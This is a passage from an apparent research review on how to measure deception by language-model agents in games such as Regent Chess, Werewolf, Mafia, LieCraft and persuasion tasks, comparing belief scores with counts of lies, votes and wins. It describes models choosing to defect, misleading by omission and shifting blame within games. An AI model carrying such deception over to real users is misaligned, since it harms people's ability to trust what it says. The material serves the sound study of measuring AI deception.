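| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, output limit 4,096 tokens | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, output limit 16,384 tokens | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
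| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

Flash-Lite's interval lies entirely below those of the three larger Gemini configurations. The other four intervals all overlap, so the order of those configurations is uncertain. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with the shorter limit also seem overconfident, since their intervals lie entirely below 50%, though Gemini's only narrowly. These intervals are calculated as if captures were independent, but several may come from the same game, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

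A player can win despite a wrong belief. In one game, Flash-Lite gave a 70% probability that the Regent was on one square, 20% that it was on another, and zero that it was on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, so Flash-Lite won.

Joshi also ran a control in which the same model played ordinary chess, with no hidden piece, against the same program and answered the belief question in the same format. Joshi measured how often the response contained a valid move and valid probabilities. In the model's first 25 moves, about 86% of responses were valid in both games. In moves 26 to 50, the rate fell to 65.7% in ordinary chess and 47.8% in Regent Chess, so more than half of the decline happens even with nothing hidden to track. The control would have been more useful if Joshi had also scored the beliefs. In ordinary chess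 the right answer is always the king, so hidden information could not have caused any inaccuracy.

### The same model in a rebuilt set-up

One person designed the game, ran the study and wrote the follow-up, and only Flash-Lite received the full set of tests. The follow-up shows how much the result depends on the model and the set-up. Joshi reran the original set-up on 100 new games, and Flash-Lite was again worse than the uniform guess, by 0.053 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.071). On the same day, he ran the same model in a rebuilt set-up, in which it gave its move and its belief separately and could reason before answering. The deficit fell to 0.010 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.023). Several smaller details also changed, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. An experiment that used one set-up for its straightforward agent and the other for its deceptive agent could therefore report an accuracy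 gap of about 0.04 even if neither agent deceived its opponent.

Newer models did better than the uniform guess in the rebuilt set-up. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash beat it by 0.010 to 0.014, and GPT-5.6 beat it by 0.007. In two runs with different output limits, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right in 65 of 106 and 57 of 96 confident captures, while Flash-Lite was right in 8 of 120 and 12 of 115 under the same conditions. The figure of 1 in 62 is therefore specific to one model in one set-up.

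It is unclear whether the newer models track the crown better or just assign lower probabilities. When the Gemini models had a chance to capture the Regent, they almost always included it among the pieces they named, but they gave it a probability of 0.5 or more only 16–22% of the time. The newer models' advantage over the uniform guess fades as the game goes on. From ply 14 it is about 0.005 or less, and for GPT-5.6 it is zero.

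The program's timetable for moving the crown may explain this. At ply 8, the program has moved the crown in only about one game in nine, not counting earlier transfers forced by an attack. At that point, a model that stores the crown's starting position can easily beat the uniform guess. By ply 14, scheduled transfers have occurred in about four games in nine, so the starting position helps less.

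### Could anyone have found the crown?

A low score may mean that the task was impossible. To test this, Joshi compared a predictor that had full access to the program's internal state with one that saw only public information. Full access hardly helped predict when the program would move the crown, because the timing is close to random. The choice of piece was much easier to predict. Given that a transfer had happened, a predictor using public features of the position ranked the right piece among its top three 83.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a naive baseline.

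Joshi argues that a player needs to know both which piece the program would crown and whether it has moved the crown, because the first is of little use without the second. None of the predictors he tested reliably beat the uniform guess once the rules no longer determined the answer. One was a hand-built tracker that used only logical deductions, for example that a piece was not the Regent if its capture didn't end the game. It improved on the uniform guess's Brier score by 0.0006 over 77 captures and by 0.0002 over 220.

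The first paper describes this tracker as having full access to the game's internal state, but the follow-up corrects that. The tracker used only public information, and some of its deductions were out of date at every capture Joshi scored, so it was weaker than described. Joshi also withdrew an earlier claim that the tracker proved the crown's location was predictable.

The failures of these few predictors don't establish a ceiling, the best expected score that the available evidence allows, because a better predictor might have scored higher. The program's policy suggests that better predictions were possible for at least part of the game. By its thirteenth move, the program has moved the crown exactly once, and the rules prevent a second transfer before its nineteenth. Between those moves, a player who knew the policy would have at most nine moments to consider for the transfer, and a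 good idea of which piece the program would have crowned at each. She could probably beat the uniform guess, but Joshi reports no test of such a player.

The model did not know the program's policy, so its own ceiling was lower. An experimenter measuring how much the program revealed should calculate the ceiling for a player who knows its code, but to judge the model fairly, she should use the ceiling for a player who has only the rules and the moves. Flash-Lite was overconfident by either standard, because a player with little evidence should spread her probabilities widely.

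An experimenter therefore has to know the ceiling before blaming the player for a low score or crediting the opponent for it. If the ceiling is the base rate, a player who scores the base rate has made no mistake. Even a straightforward agent gives nothing away in such a game, so a concealing agent can't do any measurable damage. A sound player's accuracy gap would be zero, however well the agent could hide in a more informative game.

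### Small games with a known ceiling

In small games, researchers can calculate the correct posterior exactly. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, did this for five games, including two simplified forms of poker and Liar's Dice. They asked three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters for their beliefs at every decision. They measured the error in each belief as half the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the correct ones, which ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1.

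Without memory of earlier hands, the models' average distance was between 0.25 and 0.29. This was better than the average of about 0.35 for a player who gives every possibility the same probability. But a player who states the correct starting probabilities and never updates them, whatever the opponents do, would average about 0.20. Across all three models, with and without memory, 144 of 159 scores were worse than those of the player who never updates.

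Some of these opponents bluffed, but the correct posterior already allows for equilibrium bluffing, so bluffs alone do not explain the distance. A more serious problem is that the posterior assumes equilibrium play, and only one of the four opponents was built to play that way. Another always bet, so its bets carried no information, and a model that rightly ignored them would still have lost points.

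Kingston and colleagues also check whether a model responds to the game at all. They withhold its belief score if it gives the same belief and the same action across a set of positions in which the correct posterior changes. Such a model's beliefs may be far from the truth even though no opponent has misled it.

### Hidden states that a player can relocate

The crown can move during the game, like the general in Rescue the General, which gives the experimenter more control over the hiding side. She can program that side to move the crown at random, to move it where it is hardest to find, or to make misleading moves after transferring it, such as defending the old king. The rules and the belief question stay the same in each case.

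The disadvantage is that the rules no longer fix a base rate. Ann's starting probability of 1/3 follows from the number of players, but no rule determines how often a player will move the crown or which piece she will choose. The uniform guess is a poor substitute early in the game, when the king usually still holds the crown. Later, a player who reasons well but misjudges how the program usually plays may do worse than the uniform guess. The experimenter can get a better baseline by running the program many times and recording how often each type of piece holds the crown at each stage of the game.

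The choice of program also affects how often the hidden state matters. In a check where the medium-strength program played both sides, 60% of games offered at least one chance to capture the Regent. That share fell to 8% against a harder setting and to 3–4% against programs that search further ahead. A more realistic opponent may produce too few events to score.

In *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026), the hidden state can change every turn. Players can't capture pieces, but they move them to see more of the board, move their king out of sight, and assign probabilities to the squares where the opponent's king might be. Murphy splits the expected loss into uncertainty and mismatch, much as in the earlier identity for the log score.

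When agents moved their king to squares the opponent was unlikely to see, the opponent became more uncertain but stayed well calibrated, as one would expect from concealment. Against an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the opponent's beliefs matched the king's movements less well. Murphy suggests that this agent moves against what the belief model predicts. But the belief model was trained only on games with randomly moving kings, so the mismatch may have arisen because the agent's play was unfamiliar. The play of the agents that hid their kings was also unfamiliar but caused little mismatch, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

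### Five causes of a low score and how to separate them

The player may be overconfident. To isolate this cause, the experimenter can make the evidence worthless by having the program move the crown at random and play as if the crown did not exist. A sound player's accuracy then stays at the base rate, and the program cannot be responsible if a player's accuracy falls below it.

A player may also lose track of the game and reason well about the wrong position. Chess programs store the board exactly, but *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that language models may fail to keep track of where the pieces are. Flash-Lite had trouble even when it was given the board. When Joshi asked it for a probability for every piece the program had left, instead of only the most likely ones, the share of valid answers in the opening stage fell from 90.4% to 24.6%. Nearly all the invalid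 answers included a piece that was no longer on the board or left out one that was.

One control for this is to announce where the crown is at the start and never move it. Another is to vary whether the player can see the board. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) includes a blindfold version of Chinese chess in which a model receives the moves and the changes they cause, but never the board. In a game with hidden information, comparing belief accuracy with and without the board would show how much accuracy is lost when the player has to keep track of the board itself.

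The player may also use the evidence well and still be wrong because the evidence is uninformative. The control for this is a reference predictor that knows the program's policy but sees only what the player sees. Its expected score is the highest the player could expect to reach.

An opponent's beliefs can become less accurate against a program that conceals information than against one that plays straightforwardly. Unpredictable play has a similar effect. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) does not count optimal randomized play as deceptive, and uses the term only for players who build up an expectation in order to exploit it.

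If the program being tested misleads the player, her error (her distance from the ceiling) is larger than against the straightforward program. The experimenter also needs a control program that makes the same unusual moves equally often, regardless of where the crown is. If the player does just as badly against the control, unfamiliar play is confusing her, and the program being tested has not misled her about the crown in particular. As in the crossed design, the player must have the same training in every arm.

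The next table illustrates these comparisons with invented numbers. The player has to find the crown among eight pieces, so the base-rate guess has a log score of −ln 8 = −2.08.

| Arm (all scores invented except the first two ceilings) | Ceiling | Player's log score | Distance from ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program announces the crown and never moves it | 0 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Program moves the crown at random and gives no evidence | −2.08 | −2.60 | 0.52 |
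| Straightforward program | −1.20 | −1.75 | 0.55 |
| Concealing program | −1.85 | −2.40 | 0.55 |
| Misleading program | −1.45 | −2.95 | 1.50 |

In the first arm, the player loses only 0.15, so she can mostly keep track of the crown and answer the question. In the second, she scores well below the base rate although the program gives her no evidence to misread. She is overconfident without being misled, and this lowers her score by about as much as she loses against the straightforward program.

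Her score also falls below the base rate with the concealing program. But it drops by 0.65, from −1.75 to −2.40, which is as much as the ceiling drops. The program caused that drop by withholding information, and the rest of her shortfall came from her own overconfidence. An experimenter who had run only this arm might have concluded from the score of −2.40 that the program had misled her.

The misleading program produces a gap of 1.20, of which 0.25 is due to the ceiling and 0.95 is extra error. Suppose the player is 0.90 below the ceiling against the program whose unusual moves have nothing to do with the crown. Unfamiliar play then explains about 0.35 of the extra error (0.90 minus 0.55). The remaining 0.60 or so, half of the original gap, is the effect of misleading her about the crown.

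## Counting lies, votes and wins instead of beliefs

Most benchmarks for deception in games count false statements, votes or wins instead of scoring players' beliefs. These counts are easier to collect, because researchers can usually take them from the record of a game without questioning the players about the hidden state, and for some purposes they are better. But a deceiver can do well on any of them while the opponent's beliefs become more accurate.

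### False statements

Telling a lie can give the liar away. Suppose Ben is the saboteur. Ann has seen him walk off alone, so she puts the probability that he is the saboteur at 0.6. Ben then denies that he left the group. If a saboteur would deny it half the time and an innocent player would do so a tenth of the time, her probability rises to (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.88. The lie adds one to a count of lies, even though it made Ann's belief more accurate.

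A player can also mislead without lying. Suppose Ann has seen nothing, and Ben, the real saboteur, tells her truthfully that Dev was standing by the generator when the power failed. He leaves out that Dev was repairing it. If Ann expects to hear such a report in 60% of rounds when Dev is the saboteur and in 20% otherwise, her probability for Dev rises from 1/3 to 0.6, and her probability for Ben falls from 1/3 to 0.2.

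*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by asking speakers whether they meant to deceive. Eight language-model agents play Werewolf as four villagers, two werewolves, a Seer who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who protects one player each night. After each public statement, the speaker privately labels it as honest or as an omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players judge whether the statement was deceptive and give a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Ben's remark about Dev would count as an omission if he labelled it truthfully.

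The paper's main figures come from 100 games and 7,320 statements. Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. Listeners' flags of deception matched the speaker's label 71–73% of the time (the precision), and about 52% of all the listeners' judgements were correct.

That precision is less impressive than it sounds, because 1,228 of the 1,711 judgements (72%) in the paper's breakdown by role concerned statements that the speakers themselves had labelled deceptive. A listener who flagged statements at random would therefore have a precision of 72%, and one who flagged every statement would have an accuracy of 72%. The counts in the breakdown give a precision of 77% and an accuracy of 57%, so the listeners may have been slightly better than chance.

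The 31% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In one table, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements (76%) deceptive. That table covers 324 statements, which at the reported average of 32.4 per game is ten games' worth, not a hundred. In another table, which sorts 710 statements by type, 40% are deceptive.

The labels are a bigger problem. Villagers called 107 of their 150 statements (71%) deceptive, nearly the same share as the werewolves, though they had no role to hide. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to hedging and cautious omissions. They also acknowledge that the labels are subjective and that asking for them may change how agents behave. A label that honest players apply this often doesn't isolate attempts to mislead others about who the werewolves are.

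In the paper's table, listeners flagged omissions more often than fabrications, although the paper concludes that omissions often go unnoticed while fabrications get caught. On average, 57.5% of listeners flagged an omission, 51.4% an honest statement, 40.1% a fabrication and 35.5% a distortion. Listeners flagged fabrications less often than honest statements, but there were only 28 fabrications, so their figure may be noise.

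The suspicion scores are closer to a measure of belief. By the end of the game, villagers' average suspicion was 46% for werewolves, 54% for the Seer and 52% for the Doctor. This fits the results, since the werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. Yet the paper also reports final-round suspicion of 62% for werewolves and 45% for villagers, which would mean the group was suspecting the right players. Suspicion of dishonesty also isn't the same as a belief about roles, because a Seer has good reason to be evasive.

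### Choosing to deceive and getting away with it

In most of these games, chance assigns the deceptive role, so the results don't show whether an agent would choose to deceive. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets players choose their role. Five players go through three missions. At the start of each, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector, and only defectors learn what the others chose.

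A mission has up to five events. In each event, the players pass around a hand of cards and each secretly plays one, with a chance to discard and draw again. Some cards help the mission and others harm it. The game then shuffles the five cards and reveals them, so everyone knows what was played but not by whom. The players talk, then vote on whether to continue or retreat. When the mission ends, each player names a suspect or nobody, and the group accuses a player if a majority of the cooperators named him. The defectors earn a bonus if the group accused none of them and either retreated early or saw at least three harmful cards per defector played by the defectors.

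The researchers ran over 1,000 games with 12 language models in ten settings with the same rules, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. The setting strongly affected some models. Qwen2.5, for example, cooperated 95% of the time in the insurance setting and 12% of the time on the fantasy quest.

The measure of deception skill is how often defectors came out ahead of the cooperators. Claude scored highest, winning nearly half the time it defected. But it rarely defected, and did so mostly in two settings, the fantasy quest and a crime story with the moral positions reversed. These account for over 90% of its defections if each setting contributed about the same number of missions. Claude's score therefore covers only the situations in which it was willing to deceive, while Gemini's covers nearly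 all situations. Assigning the roles at random in some games would make the two scores comparable.

A defector can also escape without misleading most of the cooperators. Suppose four cooperators know there is exactly one defector. Two of them give him a probability of 0.9, and the other two give him 0.45 and somebody else 0.5. Only two of the four name him, which is not a majority, so he gets his bonus. Their average probability for the real defector is 0.675, far above the base rate of 0.25.

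Olson and colleagues adjust accusation scores for difficulty. With one defector among the other four players, a correct accusation scores 4, a false one −1.25, and naming nobody 0.5. A cooperator maximizes her expected score by accusing her top suspect whenever she thinks the chance of being right is above 1/3. A correct accusation earns her 4 points whether her probability was 0.35 or 0.95, so a defector who lowered it from 0.95 to 0.35 would not change her score. Across the 12 models, better accusers also tended to be better defectors. That could reflect a shared skill in reading other players, or just a better grasp of the rules.

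The study also shows that counting lies might detect little of the deception. GPT-4o sorted the discussion before each accusation into four types of deceptive speech, or none, and agreed closely with human raters on 100 cases. For ten of the 12 models, outright falsehoods made up 0% of successful deceptive speech, to two decimal places. Claude's successful deceptive speech was split almost evenly between influencing others and shifting blame. Since GPT-4o gave each passage only one label, some passages labeled as other types may also contain falsehoods. Even so, a benchmark that looked for passages consisting mainly of lies would have given the best defector a score of about zero.

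### Votes

Vote counts alone don't show whether a wrong vote came from a good deceiver, an unconvincing witness or a careless listener. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduce Mafia to a game where they can estimate the three effects separately. Mini-Mafia starts with a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. It has one night, when the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then discuss for two rounds and vote on whom to arrest. The detective should vote for the mafioso and the mafioso for the detective, so the remaining villager normally casts the deciding vote.

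The model for the mafia's probability of winning, p, is

ln [p / (1 − p)] = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If the mafioso is one unit weaker than the detective, it wins 27% of games against an average villager (v = 1), 12% against a villager with v = 2, and 50% against one with v = 0, who might as well toss a coin. Because each language model plays every role with various partners, the researchers can estimate its m, d and v from wins alone.

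Ten models played 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 combinations. Villagers played by Grok 3 Mini were right 85.7% of the time, while those played by Claude Sonnet 4 were right only 50.6% of the time, close to chance. The best discloser, GPT-5 Mini, revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of its games as detective. In 69.9% of its games, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role. A mafioso facing a silent Llama may win without deceiving anyone, and in the formula such a win correctly shows up as a low d rather than a high m.

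In tests on combinations left out of the fitting, the formula's squared error was 0.0073, about a quarter lower than the error of about 0.0099 from always predicting the mafia's overall win rate of 35.4%. The headline reduction of 76.6% is relative to always predicting 50%, which gives an error of 0.0312. Some of the formula's remaining error is unavoidable, since 100 games give only a rough estimate of each win rate. In every combination, one model played at least two of the roles, so the formula is untested on games between three different models.

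The parameter m measures the mafioso's effect on votes, and a vote can depend on things other than belief. In a sample game in the paper, the detective names the mafioso, and the villager, played by Claude Sonnet 4, ends the discussion by saying it leans towards believing her. The villager then votes to arrest the detective, and the mafia wins. The result counts towards the mafioso's m, even though the villager's last words suggest the mafioso hadn't convinced it.

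Across all the games, a mafioso who spoke last won 41.5% of the time, about six points above the average. Players named Bob also won about two points more often than players named Diana. The votes don't show whether speaking last really changes what the villager believes or only changes which name is freshest when it votes.

In larger games, a well-informed player may vote wrongly on purpose. Suppose the rules let Ann secretly check one player's role, and she learns that Ben is the saboteur. If she accuses him at once, he will know about her power and may eliminate her before she can persuade anybody. She therefore votes for Cara with the others and saves the accusation for the next day. Counting votes would score this as a successful deception by Ben, even though Ann assigns probability 1 to his being the saboteur.

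*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins if the group votes him out. In 60 games with three language models, the Jester won 60–70% of the time, and the werewolves never won more than 20%. If surviving the vote measured skill at deception, the Jester would seem to be the worst deceiver in the game. Werewolves played by GPT-4.1 voted the Jester out on the first day in 60–70% of games. Under the usual rules, werewolves know who the other werewolves are, so they can't have voted for him in the belief that he was a werewolf.

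### Wins and ratings

A win depends on even more than a vote does. Suppose Ben hides in a part of the building where nobody goes and finishes his sabotage before anyone can call a vote. Ann has learned nothing about him, so her probability that he is the saboteur is still 1/3, but he gets full marks for winning. He could also convince her that Dev is the saboteur and still lose because the innocent players finish their tasks first.

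The largest set of results comes from *MINDGAMES* (2026), by the organizers and participants of a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The competition had 944 agents from 76 teams and four games, including a six-player version of Mafia. The organizers rated agents with TrueSkill, which estimates each player's skill, with an uncertainty, and changes the estimate most after surprising results. Every agent starts at 25. In the final Mafia round for small open models, RLGaming came first with 27.2, ahead of Tungsten with 23.8, each with an uncertainty of 2.8. Phoebus led the unrestricted models with 13.9, but the two groups faced different opponents, so their ratings are not comparable.

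The Mafia ratings mostly measured whether an agent could keep playing by the rules. Half of the 882 games in the final stage contained at least one error, such as an invalid move or an attempt to protect a dead player. RLGaming's agent made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made them in 129, and 61 of those games ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that stopped early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game, and few deceivers could have had much effect by then.

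*MINDGAMES* proposes treating a ranking as a measure of robustness rather than strategy when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failure comes before the halfway point. To evaluate later agents, the organizers provide a fixed set of reliable opponents and a schedule of 96 Mafia games with the roles in their normal proportions. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* addresses the same problem by separately estimating how often an agent avoids failures and how often it wins valid games. It covers two-player games, so researchers would have to extend it to Mafia.

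Even in valid games, a single rating combines skill at deceiving with skill at detecting deception. Mafia players had an advantage in the competition. One team raised its win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia was already 88–96%. Its overall rating would have risen a lot even though the agent had become no better at deceiving. Separate ratings for each side solve this, and Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* gives seven language models one rating as werewolf and another as villager.

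Game Arena, a public platform run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf as of 22 January. Models play both sides, but Kelly attributes the Gemini models' success to their ability to spot contradictions between what players claim and how they vote. This is skill at detecting deception, so their lead may have little to do with their own bluffing. Kelly gives no poker ranking because the opening tournament was due to finish two days after the announcement. On a separate poker benchmark, Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, GPT 5.2 had the highest rating of 17 models after 20,000 hands.

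Poker results also need many hands, because luck affects every pot. In the betting game, the agent that bluffs with a third of its weak hands wins an average of 1.33 per deal, with a standard deviation of 1.49, while the honest agent wins an average of 1.00, with a standard deviation of 1.00. An experimenter would need about 230 deals with each agent for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level. The Bayesian opponent's log scores average −0.375 against the bluffing agent and 0 against the honest one, and detecting that difference would take roughly a dozen deals with each, if she stated her beliefs without random variation.

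*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise in winnings with AIVAT, which corrects for luck without introducing bias and needs about a tenth as many hands. This makes winnings a better measure of poker skill, but they still don't separate bluffing from everything else a player does well.

Wins in team games are also hard to credit to individual players. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had AI models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which the members of an evil team know each other and try to stop the other players from executing their leader, the Demon. One member may invent a convincing story while another nearly gives the Demon away, and both get the same win or loss.

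### When the simpler measure is better

The next table scores the four invented games with Ben by every measure. Ann's log score is −1.10 before she has any evidence.

| What happens | False statements by Ben | Ben survives the vote | Ben wins | Ann's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben denies leaving the group, but Ann saw him go | 1 | No | No | −0.13 |
| Ben truthfully says that Dev was by the generator | 0 | Yes | Yes | −1.61 |
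| Ann knows Ben's role but votes for Cara | 0 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Ben hides and finishes before any vote | 0 | No vote | Yes | −1.10 |

Ann ends up less accurate than the base rate only when Ben points to Dev. Hiding still makes her less accurate than she would be against a straightforward Ben, who walks off alone in 60% of rounds. Against him she would average −0.95, which is 0.15 higher than when Ben hides.

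To find out whether an agent is honest, counting false statements is better than measuring beliefs. Ben's denial was a lie even though it failed, and it might have fooled a less observant player. An experimenter who scores only Ann's beliefs would miss it. Where possible, the experimenter should check statements against the game's record rather than rely on the speaker's labels. Counting false statements won't find misleading truths or omissions, and in the house-selling dialogues it agreed less well with human ratings of deception than a measure of the listener's beliefs did.

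The role choices in LieCraft are the most direct evidence of whether an agent is willing to deceive. The opponent's beliefs depend on how well the agent deceives, so an agent that constantly tries to deceive and fails would have a small accuracy gap.

Votes are a better measure than beliefs when the decision itself does the harm. If a group expels an innocent member, it matters little to him whether the others were 51% or 95% sure. Votes are also often the only data a researcher has, for example in old records of games between people. They may be more trustworthy than badly elicited beliefs, too. In MafiaScope, asking an agent the same question again at the same moment produced a different answer almost half the time, whereas a vote is a fixed part of the game.

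Winnings are the right measure for choosing the strongest poker program, because it doesn't matter whether the money came from bluffs or from careful folding. Ratings based on wins work for choosing a Werewolf agent too, as long as they exclude games that ended in errors and rate play as werewolf and as villager separately. But a higher win rate doesn't show that an agent deceives better. If it wins more often as a werewolf but the villagers' beliefs are as accurate as they are against a straightforward werewolf, its advantage probably comes from something other than deception, such as choosing better victims at night.

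## Whether a benchmark rewards changing beliefs or only inferring them

A game can hide information without giving an agent any reason to change what its opponent believes. An agent has little to gain by bluffing against a program like the one in Regent Chess, which looks one step ahead and picks among its best moves. The agent could win every game by working out where the crown is, and those wins would be no evidence that the agent can deceive.

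### Three abilities and a task for each

A player can work out a hidden state from visible evidence without thinking about anyone's beliefs. Minesweeper has only one player, who infers where the mines are from numbers showing how many lie next to a square. Ann does much the same when she sees Ben walk off alone and raises her probability that he is a saboteur. She needs to know how often saboteurs walk off alone, but not what Ben believes.

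The Sally-Anne test, a standard test of children's theory of mind, tests only the ability to infer a belief. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who has watched this has to say where Sally will look, but cannot influence her. Passing may not even require inferring Sally's belief. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, point out that a child could pass just by having learned that people look for things where they last saw them.

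A task can also make changing a belief the only difficulty. Suppose Ben is the saboteur and is told what Ann believes and how she will interpret each thing he might do. He has nothing left to infer and only has to choose an action that makes her think he is less likely to be the saboteur. In an ordinary game he must also work out her beliefs, so he may score low because he misread her, not because he can't mislead her.

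### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken because they only ask questions. They call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind, whether the prediction concerns actions, beliefs or emotions. *Functional* theory of mind is the ability to adapt to a partner by responding rationally to its behaviour. They measure it by regret, which over T rounds is

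regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t),

where r_t is the agent's reward in round t and r*_t is the reward of the best policy against that partner. We take for granted that people act on their own predictions, so asking them questions is informative about what they will do. Riemer and colleagues say that we cannot assume this of language models.

Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round. They compared language models with a simple learning program that starts without knowing the payoffs or the partner's policy.

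| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 predicted the partner almost perfectly and still played about as badly as a random player. The DeepSeek model, trained to reason before answering, played better than it could have by acting on its own predictions. But it played poorly against a partner whose moves depended on earlier rounds, with a regret of 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the learning program. These results show that a model can play better or worse than its predictions would suggest. They do not show how often this happens in newer models, because the models tested are all old or small by current standards.

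The experiment also provides little evidence about changing beliefs, because a partner that always plays Rock has no beliefs to change. The agent only has to notice the pattern and choose Paper. Riemer and colleagues propose measuring how much a task demands adaptation by taking the best policy against one randomly drawn partner, playing it against a second randomly drawn partner, and recording the regret per round. With three partners that each repeat one move, the regret is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 1. The measure is therefore high for a task in which the partners have no beliefs. This is consistent with their definition, since they say functional theory of mind does not require an explicit model of another mind.

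Questions are also worth keeping in a benchmark. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough when people want a program's insight and make the decisions themselves, though they add that a recommended action would usually help too. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and makes the accuracy of an agent's beliefs the main outcome, arguing that behaviour is a poor guide to them. A player who knows the equilibrium may depart from it out of emotion or habit. Questions also help locate a failure, because a bad move can come from a wrong belief, poor planning or clumsy execution.

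### Questions and actions on the same task

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores both changing beliefs and inferring them on the same tasks. It has 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. One agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in while only another can reach it. A task counts as solved if the objects end up in the right places and states. Afterwards, each agent answers a question about what another agent knows, such as whether its partner thinks the fridge is open.

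In the headline result, none of seven models solved any hard task in all three attempts, although they answered 45% of the questions correctly. This compares a strict measure with a lenient one, but the models solved only about 5% of the hard tasks when averaged over single attempts.

On the standard tasks, however, the gap disappears. The same models succeeded in 19% of attempts on average and answered 19% of the questions correctly. Without the three models whose missing runs counted as failures, the averages are 28% and 27%. Gemini-Flash acted correctly in 42.5% of attempts and answered 27.5% of questions correctly, while o3 acted correctly in 12.5% and answered 34.2% correctly.

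How Juneja and colleagues built the hard tasks may explain part of the difference. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that current models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This selects for tasks that models struggle to complete, but not for difficult questions, and the models answered the hard set's questions much better than the standard set's. The models' percentages and standard errors also fit 40 tasks in each set rather than the full 150.

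An audit of 40 failures gives more direct evidence of a problem with beliefs. In 37 of them, the agents failed to coordinate what they knew. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet was right only after they had put the object on the wrong one. The benchmark therefore rewards agents for changing their partners' beliefs by informing them. Some agents have private side goals, but no task is fully adversarial, so a high score would not show that a model can mislead an opponent.

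### Whether the opponent acts on a belief

An agent can benefit from changing a belief only if the opponent acts on it. A scripted opponent may meet this condition. In MindGames, Moore and colleagues' persuasion task, a program chooses among three proposals, such as policies for AI. Each proposal has three effects, for example on safety, development speed and public trust. The program counts some of these in a proposal's favor and others against it, but has information on only five of the nine effects. It always chooses the proposal that scores best on that information.

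The persuader, a person or a language model, knows all nine effects and wants the program to choose a particular proposal. At first the program prefers another one, and if it knew everything it would prefer the third. To win, the persuader has to reveal two of the four missing facts and keep back the others. A persuader who reveals six facts at random, with repeats allowed, wins about 7.5% of the time. That is the chance of picking both helpful facts and neither of the other two missing ones:

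(7/9)⁶ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶] = 0.075.

The persuader cannot lie, so it can mislead only by omission. Every fact it reveals makes the program's beliefs more accurate, yet the program still chooses something it would reject if it knew everything. The persuader would look helpful if we compared the program's beliefs with its earlier ones. Only a comparison with a straightforward agent that reveals all the facts would show a positive accuracy gap.

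### Telling the agent what the opponent believes

Another test is to give the agent its opponent's actual beliefs and see whether its score rises. Moore and colleagues did this by running MindGames in two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader sees the information and preferences of the program it is trying to persuade, so it only has to choose what to disclose. In the hidden version, it must first ask for them, because the program answers truthfully but only when asked.

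OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of revealed games. Its win rate in hidden games was not significantly above a 10% benchmark for chance, and the paper's stated differences imply that it was either 10% or 18%. The 124 human participants won 22% of revealed games and 29% of hidden ones. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested the newer model o3, which won 65% of revealed games and 6% of hidden ones.

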